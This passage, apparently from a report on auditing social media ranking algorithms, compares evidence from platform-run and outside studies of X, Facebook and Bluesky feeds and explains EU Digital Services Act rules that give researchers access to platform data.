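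A team led by the psychologist William Brady used this openness to run an experiment, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. According to Northwestern University (2026), the team recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who had been active on Bluesky during the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed imitated the engagement-based ranking of large platforms, one reduced the influence of the most extreme users, and one was chronological.

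Kellogg Insight reports that people with the engagement-based feed misjudged what others on the network thought and overestimated how much partisans disliked each other. The other two feeds showed people less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience, according to Northwestern University.

Here the researchers, unlike Gauthier or even Meta's academic partners, knew exactly what each algorithm did and when it changed. However, they tested their own imitation of an engagement-based feed. The result is evidence about engagement-based ranking, but it applies to X or Facebook only to the extent that the imitation resembles those platforms' algorithms and Bluesky's users resemble their users. The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building open-source tools so that Bluesky users can choose feeds like the ones they tested.

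### What remains out of reach

Like the extensions that only record feeds, these extensions miss phone apps, where most social media use takes place. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some participants may have spent most of their social media time on feeds the experiment didn't change. This probably made the measured effects smaller. Asking participants to switch a setting works on phones too, but researchers then have to rely on participants' own reports of which feed they used. Gauthier and colleagues could check the setting only for participants who ran the extension on a computer.

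Extensions also cannot recover posts that the platform never sends. The extensions in these experiments worked with a few dozen posts at a time, a small part of the pool that a platform's algorithm chooses from. If the algorithm has already picked the most provocative posts, the calmest one available to the researchers may be more heated than hundreds that were left out. Inserting posts from other sources helps, but Piccardi and colleagues warn that a post can mean something different in a stranger's feed, and that moving it may expose private information.

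Neither method can change a whole community's experience at once, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues' power-grid objection applies here too. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to do more good if a platform adopted them for everyone, because less polarised users share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to a feed that ranks constructive posts higher. That is plausible, but their experiment provides no evidence for it. Writers might instead learn to phrase attacks in the compassionate language that the classifier scores highly.

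Finally, outside researchers depend on features that the company can withdraw. X could remove the "Following" tab, and a redesigned page could disable an extension, as happened to two projects on Facebook in 2021. The company can also change the algorithm during an experiment, as Meta did in 2020. In a commentary that *Science* published with the Piccardi experiment, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings. Other researchers can reanalyse Gauthier and colleagues' data, but they can no longer repeat the experiment on the same algorithm, because X has replaced its ranking system since 2023.

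## How the two kinds of evidence compare in reliability

Company researchers and outsiders rarely study the same question, so readers can seldom check one group's findings against the other's. The two exceptions are whether Twitter, now X, favours the political right and whether changing people's feeds changes their opinions. Several teams with very different access to the platforms have tested each.

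### Whether Twitter and X favour the right

The main studies of real feeds differ in date, in baseline and in what they count:

| Study | Baseline | Quantity measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's own experiment, seven countries, April–August 2020 | Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed | People reached by each party's legislators | Centre-right gained more in six countries |
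| Volunteers' browsers, France, March–April 2023 | Everything the volunteers' friends posted | Share of friends' posts that appeared on screen | Left-wing users saw more of their own side among friends' posts, and more of the far right among strangers' |
| Switching experiment, US, summer 2023 | Participants' own chronological tab | Share of the first 100 posts | Conservative posts up 20%, liberal posts up 3% |
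| Scripted accounts, US, October–November 2024 | Accounts with balanced tastes | Authors' appearances, weighted by position | Each side saw more of its own, and accounts that followed nobody leaned right |
| Accounts run by a language model, US, November 2024 | The same accounts' "Following" tab | Share of posts | Right-leaning posts up 23%, no clear change for left-leaning ones |

Each of these teams found some sign that the ranking favoured the right, at least in part of the feed, and none found that it favoured the left overall. That is more agreement than one would expect from such different methods. Gauthier and colleagues, who ran the switching experiment, also cite a study of Twitter's introduction of ranking in 2016, which found that the algorithm already gave priority to right-wing content. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022 therefore can't fully explain the advantage for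 the right.

It is much harder to say whether the advantage grew after the sale, because the available figures are not directly comparable. Ranking raised the share of conservative posts relative to liberal ones by about 17% (1.20 ÷ 1.03) in the summer of 2023, and by about 31% (1.23 ÷ 0.94) among the accounts run by a language model in November 2024. But the first figure comes from real people and the second from new accounts in the month of a Republican victory, and the two teams sorted posts into left and right differently. Twitter's figures for 2020 are even less comparable, because they count people rather than posts.

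The studies disagree more about who sees the extra right-wing content. *Auditing the audits* simulated French Twitter and found that ranking mostly favoured each user's own side. The exception was far-left users, whose exposure to some far-right politicians roughly doubled under ranking. The paper attributes this to the hostility towards elites that both extremes share.

An algorithm that only matches people's tastes could therefore show far-right tweets to a far-left user. This might explain why far-left French volunteers got so many far-right tweets from strangers. It explains less well why the centre-left volunteers got nearly as many, or why the recommended feeds of the left-leaning American accounts in 2024 contained more right-leaning posts but no more left-leaning ones.

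Ranking may favour a person's own political side among posts from accounts they follow, while the posts it adds from strangers may tend to be those attracting attention, which have often come from the right. This conjecture fits most of the results above. The simulation contained no strangers' posts, so it could not have produced the second pattern. Testing the conjecture would require measuring both parts of the feed at the same time, for users of every political leaning.

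### Turning a feed on and turning it off

Meta's 2020 experiments detected no effect of ranking on political attitudes, but the switching experiment on X did. This is the best-known disagreement on this question, and most of it disappears when turning the algorithm on is considered separately from turning it off. Meta's academic partners took people off a ranked feed. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they also found no significant effect on attitudes. Their positive results came from people who switched the algorithm on, a treatment nobody tested on Facebook.

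Neither team detected a change in affective polarisation, so their findings on it do not conflict. X's algorithm seems to have shifted the opinions of newcomers, but it would be wrong to assume that Facebook's does the same. The results of the experiments are compatible with such an effect on Facebook, but only the X experiment tested how an algorithm affects newcomers.

The distinction between switching something on and switching it off cannot explain some other disagreements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite two experiments that both added something, by having people subscribe to or view particular political content, but moved polarisation in opposite directions. They also cite two experiments that both took something away, by having people deactivate Facebook. One found less polarisation, while the other found more animosity towards other groups.

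It also cannot explain why people felt warmer toward the other party when they saw less hostility on X, but showed no detectable change when they saw less on Facebook. The two results might differ mainly in precision, however. The effect on X was 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. If answers on that scale have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, which is only a guess, the effect was roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, which had about as many participants as the chronological one, could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

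The length of an experiment can also affect its results. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks, become irritable and gain weight. A researcher who stopped measuring then would conclude that smoking improves mood and keeps weight down. People may likewise be at different stages of adjustment after a one-week treatment on X and a three-month treatment on Facebook.

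### Where each kind of study goes wrong

The table below gives the likely direction of the error from each source. "Too small" means the estimate is probably closer to zero than the true effect.

| Source of error | Platform-run experiment | Joint experiment | Outside audit | Outside experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Too small, unless writers adapt to ranking | Too small, unless writers adapt | Too small, because past recommendations shape the baseline | Too small, unless writers adapt |
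| Unrepresentative users | Slight if the company samples all users | Unclear: heavy users took part | Unclear; too small if accounts follow very few others | Unclear: patient, politically interested volunteers |
| Non-compliance | Too small if users can change the setting | Slight if the company sets the feed, otherwise too small | None, because researchers assign no treatment to real users | Too small |
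| Mismeasured exposure | Reach too high if a glance counts as a view | Same | Unclear: browser extensions miss phones | Too small if phone feeds stay the same |
| Unannounced algorithm changes | Unclear: the result mixes several versions | In 2020, ranking looked more protective than usual | Unclear: a change can look like an effect of the news | Unclear: the result mixes several versions |
| Selective publication | Towards results that suit the company | Slight for preregistered outcomes, but the company can refuse experiments | Towards striking results | Towards striking results |

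Non-compliance is the easiest of these to correct. In the switching experiment, 89% of participants whose settings the team could observe were using their assigned feed. If that rate was the same in both groups, 89% of one group and 11% of the other used the algorithmic feed, a difference of 78 points rather than 100. The 4.7-point shift in policy priorities would then correspond to about 6 points (4.7 ÷ 0.78) among people who actually switched.

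Several of the errors in experiments push estimates towards zero, so a null result is weaker evidence than it may look. The error in the last row pushes outsiders' estimates away from zero, because significant results from small experiments tend to be too large and journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. The 6-point figure is corrected for one error but not for this one, so it is probably not a better guess at the truth than 4.7.

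Exposure figures can mislead even when the company records every view correctly. In 2021, Facebook began publishing a Widely Viewed Content Report, which ranked web domains by how many people had seen a link to them. In *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021), the news organisation The Markup repeated the exercise with its own paid panel. Using Facebook's method, it got a similar top 20, which is reassuring about both the small panel and the company's figures. When it instead counted every appearance of a link, many sensationalist news and opinion sites appeared in people's feeds more often than mainstream news did. A site that appears ten times a day for a devoted minority ranks much higher by this count than by Facebook's. The Markup's measure is therefore the better guide to what fills people's feeds, while Facebook's shows how widely a site is seen.

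### The missing half of Facebook's users

The data that Facebook gave academics through Social Science One was supposed to cover all its American users. *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021) reported that it covered only about half of them, the ones who had engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings. Facebook said its data for other countries did not appear to be affected.

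Engadget reported that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with the Widely Viewed Content Report that Facebook published in August 2021. Facebook apologised in September by email and in a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). The company said a corrected version would take weeks.

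The academics were angry. Megan Squire, a computer scientist who was on the call, said that every project was at risk and that "some are completely destroyed", according to Elon University. Others feared that doctoral degrees were at risk. Nathaniel Persily, a former co-chairman of Social Science One, called the episode a "fundamental breach of promises", as excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reports that one researcher apparently worried that Facebook was deliberately undermining their work.

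In July 2021, Jennifer Allen and her co-authors used the uncorrected dataset to estimate what share of the links people clicked on Facebook led to fake news. When they repeated the calculation with the corrected data, their estimate for December 2018 fell from 10% to 7% (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022, addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*). If the missing users clicked on as many links as the others, about 4% of their clicks went to fake news, since the average of 10% and 4% is 7%.

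The error therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes the suspected sabotage less likely. It also shows that mistakes in company data do not always favour the company.

Even the corrected figure of 7% was far too high for Facebook as a whole. A representative panel from the audience-measurement firm Nielsen put the share at 2.5%. The remaining gap came from a rule Facebook had disclosed, which excluded links with fewer than 100 public shares. People are more likely to publicly share fake stories they see than other links, so the rule removed a larger proportion of the other links. When Allen and colleagues applied the same rule to the Nielsen panel, its figure also rose to 7%. The disclosed rule had therefore distorted the estimate by 4.5 points, compared with 3 points for the hidden error.

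That comparison could have revealed the error earlier. The original article, published about six weeks before Facebook's admission, reported 10% from Facebook's data and 7% from the panel under the same rule. It left open whether other differences, such as phone and desktop use, might explain the gap. This was reasonable, and there were other innocent explanations. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* warns that the random noise added to protect privacy can shrink, exaggerate or even reverse a result, so a researcher who found an odd number in such a dataset would have little reason to suspect that half the country's users were missing from it.

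Giglietto succeeded because Facebook had published two sets of figures about the same activity. If the fault had affected both, they would have matched.

### How other errors came to light

Bagchi and colleagues later used the same dataset to show that Meta's emergency changes had probably affected its joint experiment on chronological feeds. They wrote in 2024 that Meta had not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to check later experiments.

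Facebook also had to change how its public report counted link views. It had counted a view whenever someone saw a post containing a link, even if the link was hardly noticeable. Academics and civil society groups objected, and Meta announced a new method in its *Widely Viewed Content Report, First Quarter 2022* (2022). The critics needed only a clear description of what Facebook was counting, not secret data.

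A fault in randomisation is harder to spot from outside. Upworthy, an online publisher, tested different headlines for its stories on randomly chosen visitors, and researchers later obtained an archive of the tests. A correction to *The Upworthy Research Archive* reports that some of the tests were not random. Upworthy's website had assigned versions properly, but the researchers and former Upworthy engineers suspect that an outside caching service, which stored copies of busy pages, delivered only one version at a time. The correction recommends excluding every test from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014 from causal research.

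Some versions in Upworthy's tests had too many visitors, which suggested a fault. If a publisher divides 10,000 people between two headlines at random, each headline should get 5,000, give or take about 100. A split of 5,400 to 4,600 would almost never happen by chance. Readers can do a rough version of this check on Twitter's experiment, whose groups of 11.6 million and 46.5 million match the planned ratio of one to four. The match is mildly reassuring about how Twitter assigned accounts, but a fault like Upworthy's arises later, when servers send out the pages. Finding one would require counts of what each group received.

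### Source code as a check

Such investigation may still be necessary when a platform publishes its algorithm. X has released more of its code than any other large social network, with a first release in 2023 and a rewritten version in 2026.

The code Twitter released in 2023 was not enough to run its ranking. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that the code did not contain the rules for ranking tweets, because models had learned them from users' past behaviour. Twitter withheld the trained models and the data, and releasing them would have violated users' privacy. It did publish the weights on replies, likes and other actions, separately from the code. Narayanan considers data much more important than code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

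The code did reveal that the company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. Narayanan points out that a score does not translate into reach in any simple way, so the audience did not necessarily grow by the same factor. A doubled score might lift one tweet from 200th place to 150th, where nobody sees it, and another from 12th to first.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the same repository after an update in September 2025. It contained about 615,000 lines of code, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards until they had fully explained it or reached something X had not published. They found 13 unpublished parts, including the ranking models, the instructions given to Grok (the language model made by Musk's company xAI) and the live settings. All 30 ranking weights had a published default of zero,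 so with those defaults the main formula would give every post a score of zero.

Some rules were complete, such as the one that dropped posts more than 48 hours old. Others had default values that X could override. By default, a reply from a stranger lost a quarter of its score for being a reply and a quarter of the remainder for coming from a stranger, which left 56% (0.75 × 0.75). The fixed bonus for subscribers no longer applied, but the ranking model still received information about who had paid. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how much difference this made.

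They also found that Grok could label posts as left, right or neutral. The label was only for keeping statistics, according to a comment in the code, and no published filter or score used it. This is modest evidence against a simple rule that boosts one party. It does not rule out a tilt that a model has learned from users' behaviour, which is a more likely source of bias than an explicit rule.

Published code can also mislead careful readers. The repository still contained parts of the 2023 system that the newer system never used, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who found those lines with a text search could easily have accused X of suppressing its rivals. Bekavac and Mayer avoided this mistake by checking whether the live pipeline could reach each piece of code.

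X published a separate, rewritten system in January 2026, and Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X left out the weights "for security reasons" and included neither the trained model nor its data. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that such releases gave "a pretense that they're being transparent".

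X has since answered part of this criticism. In May it added pre-trained model files and a program that runs the ranking from start to finish, according to xAI's *X algorithm* (2026). Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public* reports that the August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the parameters that weight different signals. Social Media Today describes a trial that lets users download the labels X has attached to their posts over the past month.

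Outsiders still could not reliably reproduce a particular person's feed. They would need the posts that X considered at that moment, the person's full history, the model in use that day and the settings for any test the person was in. They would also have to trust that the published code is the code X runs. A chatbot given the source code and a user's account data, as X suggests, would lack the same information.

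An auditor with access to volunteers' screens could run smaller checks, such as looking for posts older than the published limit or testing whether labelled posts reach fewer people. Even the age check would need care. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's French volunteers saw some tweets more than three days old, typically because someone had recently replied to them. An auditor who overlooked this might wrongly report that X was breaking its own rule.

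Code alone is poor evidence of what people see, so it is most useful after someone has measured a skew in real feeds. Researchers can then use it to identify possible causes of the skew and decide which settings or logs to request.

### Which study to trust for which question

There is a good argument for trusting company experiments more than their authorship might suggest. Companies use A/B tests to decide what to launch, so measuring badly leads to expensive mistakes. They also have random assignment, complete logs and samples that no outsider can match. Being independent does not give researchers any of these advantages. An audit with eight artificial accounts has a small sample however honest the auditors are, and academics who analyse a company's data inherit its faults, as happened to those who used Facebook's dataset.

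A company can want accurate results for its own use without wanting to publish them. Random assignment doesn't correct for experiments that the company refused to run or kept private, or for unannounced changes to the ranking. Experimental design and independence from the company protect against different errors, so a study with only one of them is reliable for some purposes but not others.

A company holdout is the best source for learning how a platform's ranking changes the reach of different groups across millions of users, provided the company publishes enough totals for others to check. Volunteers' recordings are better than artificial accounts for learning what real people's feeds contain. Artificial accounts are better for testing whether a platform treats two otherwise identical users differently, because no two volunteers are identical.

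Only experiments can establish effects on individuals' opinions. Joint experiments deserve the most weight for judging whether an effect is large, because small outside samples leave a wide range of effect sizes possible. Outside experiments deserve more weight on treatments that a company has not offered to test, such as an unfamiliar ranking formula, though their results need replication before anyone relies on the exact effect size.

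None of these studies can measure how ranking affects a whole society. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research comparing places where the internet or social media spread at different times. This research fairly consistently links social media to more hate crime, lower trust and more support for populists. Such comparisons can capture effects on whole communities that experiments on individuals miss. But they depend on the places not differing in other relevant ways, and they cannot separate the effects of the ranking algorithm from those of everything else that arrived with it.

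## Legal rights for researchers to obtain platform data

Outsiders trying to check a company's account of its own algorithm mostly lack exposure logs and the results of past tests. Since 29 October 2025, the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has given researchers a legal way to request both. The DSA sets transparency, audit and data-access duties for very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube have been designated as such platforms for years. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, added Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

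Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two rights. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a platform directly for data that anyone can see on its site. Under paragraph 4, they can ask a national regulator to make the platform hand over data that it does not publish. Both rights cover only research on "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, and negative effects on elections and public debate. A study of whether X's ranking favours one party before a French election should therefore qualify, but the same study of a Canadian election would not. Researchers don't need to be based in the EU, according to Bruns, so a Canadian could apply to study the French election.

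### Public data, from the platform itself

Researchers request public data through the platform's own form. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, protect the data and ask for no more than the research needs. Both universities and nonprofits can apply. The legal text reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* requires the platform to give researchers who meet these conditions access "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible.

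Public data cannot show who saw a post, so they do not measure amplification on their own, but they can supply a baseline. Paragraph 12 could again let auditors count friends' posts, as Bouchaud and colleagues did through Twitter's old free interface.

Platforms differ widely in how often they approve researchers' applications for data. The Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, runs a tracker to which researchers report the outcomes of their applications. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a talk by two members of the project, reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Researchers may be more likely to report refusals than approvals, but that would presumably affect both platforms, so it is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

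The project also found that some platforms demanded information the law does not require, or rejected applicants on grounds it does not allow. Researchers who are approved may still not get usable data. Those who compared the official data with pages they had scraped found repeatedly that the official data was incomplete. They could spot the gaps only because they had another source, as with the Facebook dataset that was missing half of its American users.

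A researcher whose request a platform rejects can complain to a regulator or to the Commission. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the Commission won't rule on individual cases, but it uses complaints to look for a pattern of breaches. In February 2025, a Berlin court issued an interim order requiring X to give election data to Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, but Peers notes that courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue to enforce the DSA.

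### One request for non-public data

Suppose three political scientists at a Dutch university want to know whether Instagram's ranking gave some parties extra reach in the months before a Dutch election. They want records of the posts shown to a random sample of Dutch users, and the results of any A/B tests that changed the ranking of political posts in those months. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), a supplementary law usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure they have to follow.

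A Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that enforces the DSA, vets such requests. Meta has its EU base in Dublin, so the decision belongs to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. The team has to show seven things:

1. They belong to a research organisation.
2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They have disclosed their funding.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
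5. They need these data, for this period, and the request is proportionate.
6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do to reduce them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

The team applies through an online portal to either the Irish or the Dutch coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to start with their own country's authority, because Ireland expects so many applications. In that case, the Dutch authority would give an initial assessment and the Irish one would decide. The team must also consider whether public data would be enough. If it requests data it could get elsewhere, it must justify the request, for example with evidence that the other source is unreliable.

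The Irish coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to decide. It can take longer if it explains why and sets a new date, and the delegated act does not limit the extension. If it approves the application, the political scientists become "vetted researchers" for this project only. The coordinator then sends Meta a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the deadline and the form of access. It also publishes an overview of the request on the portal.

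Meta can't simply refuse a request. It can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if giving access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request's purpose. The coordinator then judges how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already deal with it. Under the delegated act's preamble, commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal.

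If Meta still objects, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, which the coordinator is free to decline. When mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Meta can also go to court at any stage. A fully contested request could run as follows:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Coordinator answers | 15 days |
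| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

This adds up to nearly eight months, before any extension, public holiday or lawsuit, and before Meta has had time to prepare the data.

The coordinator also decides how the team will work with the data. Meta might send them the files, but for data as sensitive as exposure histories the coordinator would probably require a secure processing environment, a computer system where researchers can analyse data without taking a copy away. Each researcher has a personal login, and the operator records who accessed what. Meta or a third party could run the system. A third party seems preferable for a study that might embarrass Meta, since the operator could presumably see which analyses the researchers were trying. Meta would also have to provide the documents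 needed to understand the data, and could not forbid standard statistical software.

The political scientists would need a separate application, with its own security plan, to put the same question to TikTok.

### What researchers can ask about ranking

The preamble to the delegated act gives examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. The Weizenbaum Institute reads paragraph 4 as covering internal documents too. These categories include almost everything described in earlier sections as missing from outside audits.

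Exposure histories would cover phones, which browser extensions miss, and researchers could draw a random sample of users instead of relying on volunteers. But histories from a ranked feed still need a baseline. The DSA obliges the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and people who choose that feed could serve as a comparison group. They differ from other users, as the people on X's chronological tab did, so researchers would want to match the two groups on their interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in September 2026. According to the guidelines, a platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile people while they use the feed without profiling. Matching may therefore be difficult, because a platform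 that complies will have less data on those users' interests to share with researchers.

Test results avoid this problem because the company has already assigned users at random. The preamble's list of examples includes tests of new features before their launch. Twitter's holdout would not quite match that description, since it ran for years after the ranked timeline launched, but the list is not exhaustive.

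The greater difficulty is knowing which tests exist. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues don't have to be complete, and Bruns describes those published so far as highly superficial. Researchers may request data that a catalogue leaves out, so rather than guess at a particular test, the Dutch team might do better to ask for every ranking test that met a description, such as all those that measured political content among more than 100,000 Dutch users. A complete set would also protect them from the bias that arises when a company publishes only three of its eight experiments. No coordinator has yet said whether such a broad request would count as proportionate.

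A log of ranking changes would be nearly as useful. With such a log, the academics who studied Facebook in 2020 would have known about Meta's emergency measures. The preamble mentions these logs only in connection with content moderation, but platforms must also give vetted researchers the logs they need to understand the data they receive. A team with exposure histories could reasonably argue that it can't interpret them without knowing when the ranking changed.

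Paragraph 4 gives access only to data that a platform already has. It does not let researchers order a new experiment.

### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier*, published in *Media, Technology and Governance*, that platforms benefit from this gap. Platforms tend to treat data as sets of numbers that they have defined in advance, aggregated and stripped of identities. Researchers in the humanities and some social sciences work with other material, such as documents, images and records of how people made a decision.

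The narrow reading would rule out most serious work on amplification. If Meta gave the Dutch team only the average share of political posts in people's feeds, the team could not recalculate that average for different groups or find an error in it. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the delegated act, whose examples include the exposure histories of individual users.

Internal documents are harder to classify as data. The leaked papers about Facebook's 2018 ranking change were valuable mainly because staff had written down what they tested and why managers rejected some remedies. A table of test results is clearly data, but a presentation explaining the table might count as data, as documentation that researchers need to understand the data, or as neither. Platforms can fairly argue that a right to data does not include a right to read their employees' correspondence. A coordinator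 might accept a request for the presentation and reject one for the emails about it, but nobody has tested this.

Platforms and researchers also disagree about which data are public, according to Bruns. Whether data are public determines who decides on a request for them. If a platform successfully argues that view counts are not public, for example, a researcher has to go through a coordinator to get them.

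### The first applications

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and they commonly addressed the risks of illegal content, advertising and AI features. Bruns reports that the coordinators had approved none by 16 September. By then, the usual 80 working days had run out even for an application submitted on 19 May. Coordinators go through several rounds of questions with applicants before considering approval, which probably explains much of the delay.

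One refusal is public because two of the applicants wrote about it. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe a request about the 2024 Romanian presidential election, in which TikTok seemed to have helped amplify some candidates through hidden influencer marketing and live streams. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool had failed to deliver. They also asked for non-public data, including posts that users had reported, records of sharing outside the app, and moderators' internal guidelines.

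The applicants applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they belonged to a research organisation, or given enough evidence of their commercial independence, data security, need for the data or plans for publication. The Irish coordinator seems to have accepted the other two, their funding disclosure and the purpose of the research, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to study political amplification.

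The oddest failure was on affiliation, since the applicants worked full time at universities. They had submitted documents that were not in English or Irish, the only languages the Irish coordinator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of the outcome because they prepared the request like a grant application, when they were asking a public authority for a legal decision that a platform could challenge in court. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also note that they applied before the Dutch and Irish authorities had published much of their guidance.

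The team blames itself too much, since two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure and still misjudged what the coordinator wanted. Researchers at a small university with no specialist lawyers would presumably find it harder. But a coordinator that approved weak applications would risk an early defeat in court, and a leak from one of the first projects could discredit the whole scheme. The record so far does not show whether the standard is too high or the early applications were too weak. It also does not show how platforms will behave, because they can't contest a request until a coordinator has issued one.

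Goanta and Iamnitchi raise another problem that would remain even if approvals became routine. Vetted researchers will generally be unable to share the data with anyone outside the team, including the referees who review their articles. Readers would have to trust the researchers much as they now trust the company. The overviews on the portal should help, because a second team could request the same data and repeat the analysis, though it would have to go through the whole procedure itself.

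### Fines, preliminary findings and appeals

The Commission enforces both rights against the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. So far, its cases on researchers' access have concerned public data.

The European Commission opened its case against X on 18 December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). This was the first fine under the DSA. The three breaches were refusing researchers access to public data, giving paying accounts a misleading blue checkmark, and keeping a poor archive of advertisements. X then had 90 working days to submit a plan to address the archive and researchers' access to data. It could face further periodic penalties if it failed to comply, according to EU Reporter.

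The Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026. X agreed to process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and stop using its terms to forbid them from scraping public posts. The promise on scraping may matter most, because the charges for automated viewing in X's terms were enough to alarm a university's lawyers.

However, the Board for Digital Services, the national regulators' joint body, found the proposed changes only partially adequate and the arrangements for auditing them insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points in response and accepted the plan. X has until January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an outside audit of it. If X meets that deadline, researchers will have waited just over three years since the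 case opened.

X is also contesting the fine. *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that the EU's General Court registered three cases on 16 February 2026, brought by Elon Musk, by X.AI Holdings, and by X's operating company together with X Holdings. The agreement on the plan does not halt this appeal, according to *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (BSS, 2026).

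The cases against Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. On 24 October 2025, the Commission announced its preliminary view that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It suspected that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had set up burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). TikTok's high approval rate is therefore weaker evidence of adequate access than it seems. The Commission's May 2026 list of enforcement steps on public data included the fine on X and binding promises from the shopping site AliExpress, but no final decision on Meta or TikTok.

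### Privacy, secrecy and speech

The people whose data is in an exposure log have not agreed to let academics study them. Under the delegated act, a platform still cannot use privacy law as a general reason to refuse access, because a reasoned request legally obliges it to share the data. The researchers need their own legal basis, such as a task in the public interest, and have to assess the risks to the people concerned. The main safeguard is the secure environment, which should leave vetted researchers with no copy of the data to pass on. Aleksandr Kogan could pass Facebook users' details to Cambridge Analytica because he had a copy. The safeguard is weaker when a coordinator allows researchers to store the files themselves.

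Platforms also worry about security and trade secrets. The law calls for changing how researchers access the data before limiting what data they can get, and coordinators can consult independent experts on whether a claimed danger is real. They may need that help because they have only 15 days to rule on a technical objection from a company that knows its own systems far better than they do.

The free speech objection has come mostly from the United States. President Trump called the fine on X censorship, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people. They included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X had sued over its research. *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), published by ADF International, a campaign group that supports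 X's appeal, describes the whole DSA as censorship.

Giving researchers access to public posts does not remove any of them, so "censorship" describes the access rules poorly. The critics' better argument is that the rules could contribute to censorship indirectly. The DSA also obliges platforms to reduce systemic risks, some of them loosely defined, and the Commission expects researchers' findings to help it enforce the law. Anyone who thinks these duties push companies to suppress lawful opinions has reason to distrust research that helps enforce them. But researchers could use the same data to show that a platform was suppressing a political view. Conservatives' best evidence about whether Twitter was silencing them came from the company's study of its own ranking, and they had to wait for Twitter to publish it.

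### Britain and the United States

Britain has no working scheme that gives researchers similar rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The Act gives researchers no access to data until ministers make those regulations. In July 2025, Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out options ranging from clarifying the existing law to creating an independent body to manage access.

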